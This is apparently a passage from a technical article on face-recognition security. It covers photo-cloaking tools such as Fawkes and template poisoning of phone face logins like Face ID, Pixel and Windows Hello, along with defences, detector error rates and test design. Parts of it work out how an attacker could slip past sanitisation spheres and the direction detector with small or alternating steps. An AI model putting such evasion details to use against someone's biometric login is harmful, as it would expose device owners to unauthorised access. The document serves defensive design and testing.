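Shan and colleagues say the changes Fawkes makes are barely detectable on a full-size colour image. Cherepanova and colleagues disagree, and mention a *New York Times* journalist who found that the altered photos she was shown were heavily distorted. The Fawkes team attributed this partly to unusual samples in a public photo collection and updated the software to prevent it.

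Stronger protection tends to require more visible changes. Against an extractor trained intensively to resist alterations, Fawkes protected its user 64% of the time at its normal setting, which limits visible difference to 0.007 on a scale that measures changes in image structure. Full protection required raising that limit above 0.01.

*AuraMask* (2026) instead hides the alteration in a visible filter, like those people already apply to photos for effect. This takes one to three seconds per photo, while older tools can take minutes. Its developers compared it with Fawkes and LowKey on extractors including FaceNet and ArcFace, but these are too old to show whether it works on current ones.

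A program may still detect an alteration that people can't see. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that was 99.1% accurate even at the weakest Fawkes setting. They add that detection could itself harm the user, because the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

### Why this doesn't carry over to a face login

A phone's owner wants the phone to recognise them, so enrolling with altered samples would only lock them out. It would also be hard to do, because the phone's own camera takes the samples, both at enrolment and at later updates, and nobody can edit the pixels first.

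Wenger, Shan and colleagues leave one-to-one systems out of their survey mainly because these systems need the user's consent. They add that a one-to-one system is technically a search of a database with one person in it. That is true of how the faces are compared, but LowKey's success rates don't apply to a login because they measure how often matching fails.

Logins that accept uploaded photos are a partial exception, since a dishonest user can edit the file. But that user normally wants the stored face to match two people, as with a passport morph, and neither Fawkes nor LowKey is designed to do this.

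### What the operator of a photo gallery should check

The operator should first find out which photos came from the web or from the people they show, and when. Photos from before July 2020, when Fawkes came out, are unlikely to contain this kind of alteration. Photos that an official took with a controlled camera are safer still. Keeping the original files as well as the embeddings helps, because a new extractor can't recover anything from an old embedding. Storing each photo separately also prevents altered photos from affecting the good ones.

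Comparing the photos filed under one name can reveal altered ones. If the photos form two distinct groups, the person may have altered some of them, but a clerical error or a large gap in age may also be the cause. Shan and colleagues found that this check could expose Fawkes users when the operator had some of their unaltered photos, but that a user could avoid it by choosing a less distant target. If every photo is altered, there may be only one group, and a program trained to detect the effects of known tools is a better check, though it needs retraining as new tools appear.

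Running a second extractor of a different design is probably the most useful precaution. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a more resistant network, which they used only when MagFace found no close match. Fewer than 2% of unaltered search photos needed the second network, and accuracy on ordinary photos didn't fall. If a person reviews the results, the system can show the best candidate from each extractor. The operator should test the combination on altered photos that go through the system's own detection and alignment, at the threshold or list length used in real searches.

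Altered photos can also implicate the wrong person. Fawkes moves the embeddings of a user's photos towards another person's, so a search for someone who looks like that person could return the user's name. A reviewer should therefore compare the faces by eye rather than rely on the similarity score.

Operators need to take the same care when they add search photos to the gallery. According to Wenger, Shan and colleagues, US border authorities photograph foreign travellers on arrival and add the photos to a larger database. If the traveller's identity is certain, this gives the operator a new, unaltered photo. If the name comes only from the face search, a mistaken match puts one person's face under another person's name, and later searches can repeat the error.

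## Defending and testing a face login that updates its templates

When a phone adds a stranger's face to its owner's template, the error is much like a border agency filing a photo under the wrong name. But the phone's maker has more control, because it decides which faces can be added to the template and how long they stay.

### What vendors publish about updates

Face ID still updates a template after a successful match, or after a near miss followed at once by the passcode. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the phone discards the embedding added in either case after a finite number of further matches. It discards one added after the passcode sooner if the user stops matching against it.

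Face ID discards added samples after a limited number of matches, which weakens the assumption by Lovisotto and colleagues that the template keeps every accepted sample. Apple's original guide to the feature, the *FaceID Security Guide*, already mentioned this expiry. On an iPhone, a planted sample would eventually disappear unless the attacker renewed it, perhaps by unlocking the phone with their own face. How long this would take is unclear because Apple doesn't publish the number of matches. It also doesn't disclose its thresholds or whether it compares a face with an average, the nearest stored sample or something else.

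Google discloses less about its Pixel phones. *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* explains that the phone updates the owner's face model with face images from normal use, so that it recognises the owner in more situations. Google doesn't specify which logins cause an update, how close the match must be or how long the new data lasts. The owner needs a PIN, pattern or password to enrol, but Google doesn't say whether an update ever requires one.

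Other Android phones may follow different rules. The Android Open Source Project (2018), in its interface for face sensors, required a PIN or similar proof before enrolment but didn't mention template changes during an ordinary login. It gave each set of enrolled faces an ID number, which had to change when somebody enrolled a new face and stay the same outside enrolment. On a phone built to that interface, software that relied on the number to detect new faces would miss a face added by a template update.

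Windows Hello leaves more of the updating to the user. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, written for Windows 10, recommends additional enrolments for people who sometimes wear certain glasses or whose faces have changed a lot, and doesn't mention automatic updates. The University of Michigan's *Improve Windows Hello Recognition on MiWorkspace Computers* directs users to an "Improve recognition" button in the settings. Lovisotto and colleagues noted that Windows asked for the PIN or password before such an update.

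| | Face ID | Pixel Face Unlock | Windows Hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an update | A successful match, or a near miss followed at once by the passcode | Normal use, but the exact trigger isn't public | The user starts it in the settings |
| Passcode or PIN before an update | Only after a near miss | Not disclosed | Yes, according to Lovisotto and colleagues |
| Failed attempts allowed | Five | Not stated on Google's page | Not stated on Microsoft's page |
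| How long new data lasts | A finite number of matches, which Apple doesn't publish | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The limit of five comes from Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, which adds that the phone may offer the passcode sooner. For the two weaker of its three security classes, Android requires the PIN after three wrong attempts or four idle hours. An older edition of the Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules required a pause of at least 30 seconds after five failed attempts.

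Windows Hello also combines authentication with identification, because it compares a face with the templates of everyone enrolled on the computer. Microsoft raises the match threshold when there are several users. Logging in to a family computer therefore involves a small one-to-many search, and a poisoned template could affect a login even when nobody has claimed to be the victim.

None of this shows that any of these products is vulnerable to poisoning. The laboratory attacks used public networks and ordinary colour photos, whereas Face ID measures depth and Windows Hello uses near-infrared light. But keeping a rule undisclosed doesn't show that a product is safe, and outsiders can't calculate how many steps an attack would need unless they know the thresholds and the matching rule.

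### What each defence stops and what it costs

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passcode before each update | Outsiders who don't know the passcode | A relative or colleague who does | Interruptions, and probably fewer updates |
| Stricter update threshold | Samples that barely pass the login | A longer series of smaller steps | The template misses larger changes in appearance |
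| Permanent enrolment samples as a fixed reference | A series of steps that leads far from the owner | Attackers who already resemble the owner | The owner must re-enrol after a large change |
| Limit on drift | Fast movement of the template | Slower movement | A new beard can look like an attack |
| Liveness check | Many prints, screens and masks | A live attacker with unusual glasses or a patch | Extra hardware or computation, and some refusals of the owner |
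| Limit on failed attempts | Attackers whose samples usually fail | Attackers whose samples usually pass | More PIN requests |
| Rollback to an older template | Damage done since the older copy | A repeat of the attack | Recent genuine changes are lost |
| Re-enrolment | All samples planted earlier | A new attack | The owner's time |

A passcode is the strongest of these defences against a stranger, because it doesn't depend on how well the network separates faces. But it has to be tied to the picture being added to the template. If a phone collected pictures all week and added them when the owner next typed the passcode, the owner would be approving pictures they had never seen. After a near miss, Face ID avoids this by taking a new picture once the user has entered the passcode.

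A designer could avoid extra interruptions by taking that picture whenever the phone requires the passcode anyway. An iPhone requires the passcode after a restart or after 48 hours without an unlock. It also does so when nobody has entered the passcode for six and a half days and nobody has used face or fingerprint recognition for four hours. These pictures would probably be frequent enough to follow a growing beard, but not to cover every kind of lighting.

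Limits on failed attempts do little against an attacker who knows the network. In the simulation by Lovisotto and colleagues, the system using FaceNet accepted 79% of the samples chosen by their method. If attempts were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.04%. Limits are more useful against attackers who prepare samples on a different network, since most of these attackers never got a sample accepted.

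Liveness checks also reduce the attacker's chances without eliminating them. Android measures a spoof acceptance rate (SAR), the share of attempts with a photo, video or mask that unlock the phone. It allows a rate of up to 7% in its strongest class and up to 30% in its weakest. With three independent attempts, an attacker would have a 20% chance of getting in at a 7% SAR and a 66% chance at a 30% SAR.

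### A fixed reference and a moving one

The enrolment samples help defend the template when the system also uses them as a fixed reference and compares every new sample with them before an update. Keeping them in the template isn't enough by itself, because under the nearest-sample rule they stay there throughout the attack and don't slow it down.

Let a be the largest distance from the enrolment average at which a sample may enter the template, and R the acceptance distance for a login. If the enrolment samples are also within a of their average, so is every other stored sample, and so is any average of them. A face has to come within R of one of these to get in. The system therefore refuses every face that is further from the enrolment average than

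a + R

no matter how many updates the attacker makes.

In the toy login, R is 0.80 and the stranger is 1.02 away, so a has to be less than 0.22 to keep the stranger out permanently. But the owner's best attempt was 0.28 away, so the template would never update. For ResNet-50, where unrelated people are about 1.41 apart, the experiment's acceptance distance of 0.923 would require an a of less than 0.49. With a stricter acceptance distance of 0.60, a could be as high as 0.81. By this arithmetic, a fixed reference blocks fewer of the owner's updates when the login is strict than when it is loose. Siblings are closer than 1.41, so a fixed reference protects less well against them.

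Template sanitisation, which Russu describes, uses a moving reference instead. The system centres a sphere on the average from k updates ago. If the current average is outside the sphere, the system restores the older average. Otherwise, it moves the sphere forward by one update.

This limits how fast the template moves, but not how far. With a finite window of n = 10, an attack sample moves the average by up to 0.1r, where r is again the update distance. If k is 5 and the sphere has a radius of 0.3r, five full steps cover 0.5r and cause a rollback, but steps of 0.06r never do because five of them cover only 0.3r. An attacker who has to move the template by r would then need 17 samples instead of 10.

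Lovisotto and colleagues object that genuine updates can also move a template quickly in one direction. In their data, photos of a man with a moustache formed a separate group, which a fairly small sphere would exclude. They accept that sanitisation can stop poisoning, but point out that its developers didn't measure how many genuine updates it would block.

They make the same criticism of the method by Kloft and Laskov, which stops learning when the system refuses too many legitimate samples. On a phone, the method also needs a separate set of photos known to show the owner, and their own attack hardly increases refusals of the owner. A manufacturer could set aside some enrolment pictures for the check, but learning would still continue while the template accepted both people.

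### Detecting updates that point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of updates. The attacker has to move the template towards one particular face, so the attack samples should all be on roughly the same side of the owner's average. Genuine samples should be more scattered.

Write c for the owner's current average and x₁ and x₂ for two consecutive new samples. Their directions are d₁ = c − x₁ and d₂ = c − x₂. The detector calculates the cosine of the angle θ between them:

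cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ × ‖d₂‖)

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The system flags the pair if the cosine is above a threshold.

Suppose two attack samples give the directions (0.5, 0.1, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0). Their dot product is 0.22 and their lengths are about 0.51 and 0.45, so the cosine is about 0.96. Two genuine samples with directions (0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) give a cosine of about 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the attack. Halving the length of each attack step wouldn't change the cosine, so an attacker can't avoid this check by moving slowly, though that does work against the sphere.

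To find out how often genuine updates look suspicious, the researchers assembled about 1.13 million of them from photos of the victims. Each sequence contained photos with something in common: facial hair, glasses or sunglasses, a similar head position, or an age within the same three-year range. They put the photos in each sequence in random order and compared them with the sequences from their attack. The table gives the detector's EERs, at which it flags the same share of genuine pairs as it misses of malicious ones:

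| What the genuine photos had in common | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age range | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Head position | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses cause about twice as many errors as the other factors. Sunglasses move embeddings in a very consistent direction, possibly because the networks' training data included few examples of them. The detector is therefore especially likely to mistake an owner who has just started wearing sunglasses for an attacker.

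A threshold set on FaceNet worked almost equally well on ResNet-50, but one set on VGG16 raised one of ResNet-50's two error rates to 13.9% overall and to 27.0% for glasses. A vendor that replaces its network should set the threshold again.

Lovisotto and colleagues' detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second injected sample, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's undisguised images. The system then removed the malicious samples. This result is better than the EER of 7.7% for single pairs suggests. At that rate, one comparison should catch about 92% of attacks. Two independent comparisons should catch over 99%, but two consecutive attack samples give only one comparison. The first pair in an attack may be easier to recognise than later ones, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

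The figure below 6% comes from a login that compares faces with an average. Under the nearest-sample rule, a single attack sample is often enough, so the attacker may get in before the detector has two attack samples to compare. If the attacker's next login without glasses also updates the template, the detector may flag it, but only after the attacker has logged in at least once.

### When the attack samples don't arrive in a straight line

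An attacker may escape detection without varying the direction. The detector compares consecutive updates, and in the experiment no genuine login came between the attack samples. On a phone in daily use, one often will, and the detector will then compare an attack sample with a genuine one, whose direction is usually different.

If the system instead compared each new sample with the previous 20, it would flag about 80% of genuine updates, assuming a false alarm rate of 7.7% per comparison and independent comparisons. Reducing these false alarms would require a much stricter threshold for flagging, which would also miss more attacks.

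Lovisotto and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and deliberately varies the direction. Geometrically, this could work. If samples alternate between 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right of the line towards the attacker's face, consecutive directions are at right angles, so their cosine is zero, but each sample still moves the template forward by 71% of a full step. With a finite window, n = 10 and two people 2r apart, the attacker first gets in after 15 samples instead of 10.

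Avoiding the detector completely would take little extra effort, but the calculation assumes an attacker who can place each embedding exactly. An attacker who can only change the colours of a pair of glasses has far less control, and every sideways movement uses up some of the distance that the update threshold allows. It is not known whether a real attacker could do it. Designers should still assume that one might, because the detector's published success rate was measured only against attackers who did not try to avoid it.

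Checking new samples against a fixed reference covers both weaknesses, because the check measures how far each sample is from enrolment, regardless of the route or what happened in between. The detector is most useful as an addition to this check, to catch attackers whose faces are similar enough to the owner's to get in without leaving the permitted region.

### Living with false alarms

Suppose a system checks 10,000 updates, one of them malicious, with a detector that wrongly flags 7.7% of genuine updates and misses 7.7% of malicious ones. It will flag about 770 genuine updates and has about a 92% chance of flagging the malicious one. Even if it does, about 770 of the 771 alarms are false, so an alarm is very weak evidence of an attack.

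If a phone updates its template 20 times a day, this means about three false alarms every two days. Locking the phone, deleting the template or warning the owner at every alarm would be intolerable, and owners would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The system can instead let the owner in without storing the new sample. This loses about 8% of updates, and the owner doesn't notice. If the previous sample was part of the suspicious pair, the system has to remove it too, as in the experiment, so the loss may be nearer 15%.

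Asking for the passcode is reasonable only after several alarms. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur in about 59 of 10,000 checks, compared with 770 for single alarms. In practice two in a row would be more common, because an owner who puts on sunglasses keeps them on, and each sample belongs to two consecutive pairs. The passcode request could still help this owner if the phone then added a new picture with the sunglasses, as Face ID does after a near miss.

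The 7.7% rate may be too high or too low for a real phone. The researchers chose genuine photos that had something in common, which makes their directions more similar than in a random mixture. But someone who unlocks a phone five times at the same desk produces pictures that are more alike than photos from different occasions. A vendor could measure the rate on volunteers' phones before deciding what the alarm should do.

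### A test in order

Android's published protocol for face unlock begins by deleting all existing face profiles and enrolling a new one. The tester then tries to unlock the phone with photos, videos and masks of the owner. The protocol doesn't mention template updates, so a phone could pass with a fresh template and behave differently after a month of use. A test for poisoning has to follow the template over time:

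1. List everything that learns. For each part, record what can change it, which threshold applies, whether a passcode is necessary and when old data expires. If only the template changes after delivery, the rest of this test can concentrate on it.
2. State the attacker. Specify whether they know the network, the matching rule and the defence, what pictures of the victim they have, how many visits they can make and whether they must pass the camera and the liveness check.
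3. Choose the attacker-victim pairs before seeing any results. Include randomly chosen pairs for an estimate of the average risk and a separate group of similar-looking people, such as siblings, for the worst case.
4. Measure the attacker's IAR, the FAR for other people and the victim's FRR before the attack and after every update. For the FRR, use images of the victim that aren't in the template.
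5. Repeat the test with genuine updates between the attack samples, in several proportions. Afterwards, let the victim use the system normally and check whether the attacker can still get in.

The measurements in the fourth step can spoil the experiment, because if the system updates after a successful match, each test image may also change the template. In a laboratory system, the tester can copy the template after each update and measure the rates on the copy with learning switched off. A finished phone doesn't allow this, so the vendor would have to supply a test version.

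Android's spoof test may have a similar problem. The tester makes at least ten attempts against each enrolled face. On a phone that updates its templates, a successful spoof could make the next one easier, so the attempts would not be repetitions of the same experiment.

The three rates together show what kind of damage the attack has done:

| IAR | FRR | FAR | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
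| Rises | Steady | Steady | The template accepts the attacker as well as the owner |
| Rises | Rises | Steady | The template is moving from the owner to the attacker |
| Steady | Rises | Steady | The attack is locking the owner out |
| Rises | Steady | Rises | The template has become looser for everyone |

The most serious error is testing only a frozen template, because the attack works only if the template updates. Reporting the FAR instead of the IAR can hide an attack that succeeded completely. Testers also mislead themselves when they feed image files straight into the network and describe the result as an attack on a phone. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a defence works because one weak attack failed. The tester should repeat the attack with full knowledge of the defence, and run the defence on genuine updates to measure how often it wrongly rejects them.

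### How many trials are enough

Suppose that no attack succeeds in N independent trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

| Trials without a success | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
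| 150,000 | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |

A hundred failures in a row still allow a true success rate of nearly 3%, and that limit holds only if the attempts are independent. Ten attempts by each of ten attacker-victim pairs make 100 attempts, but if the outcome depends mainly on how similar the two people are, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 100. It is safest to count one result per pair, such as whether the attacker got in within ten attempts, with a fresh enrolment for each pair.

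Android's guidance sets a minimum of ten faces and ten attempts per face for a spoof test, but recommends enough attempts for a margin of error of five percentage points. That takes 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours for ten people at 30 seconds per attempt. More attempts on the same ten people can't show how much the result would differ for other people.

Much larger numbers are necessary for ordinary false acceptances. Microsoft's *Windows Hello biometric requirements* demands a FAR below 1 in 100,000 and gives this formula for the number of comparisons needed to support a claim:

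1 / (1 − confidence) × 1 / FAR

Microsoft's rule requires 2.5 million comparisons at 96% confidence, while the formula for zero successes would require only about 322,000. The rule is less cautious than these figures suggest, because Microsoft lets the tester obtain the 2.5 million by comparing 2,237 samples with one another. Each sample then takes part in 2,236 comparisons, so the comparisons are far from independent. Even with more comparisons, the test would measure the error rate only for strangers and clean templates, and an attacker's updates may change that rate.

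### What a certificate covers

Android phones need a test by an independent laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*, the laboratory measures the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) and verifies the false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR). These measurements can miss template poisoning. The spoof test checks whether a picture or mask of the owner unlocks the phone, and the FAR test checks whether random strangers can unlock it. Neither requires the tester to try the attacker's own face after a successful spoof.

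Android doesn't separately measure how often face logins accept human impostors, because it considers the spoof test enough to give a lower bound. That is reasonable for an impostor who tries to look like the owner, but it doesn't cover an attacker whose earlier samples are in the template. Android also acknowledges that its test leaves out attacks that use lights or special patterns instead of a likeness of the owner, which seem to include printed glasses and patches.

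The ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover detecting presentation attacks, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless login, runs its own certification of biometric components. A certificate under either scheme is evidence about poisoning only if the test plan included template updates and a later attempt with the attacker's own face. A buyer can't assume this from the scheme's name and should ask the laboratory whether updating was active during the test, how many logins came before the FAR measurement, and whether anyone whose disguise or spoof succeeded later tried to log in without it.
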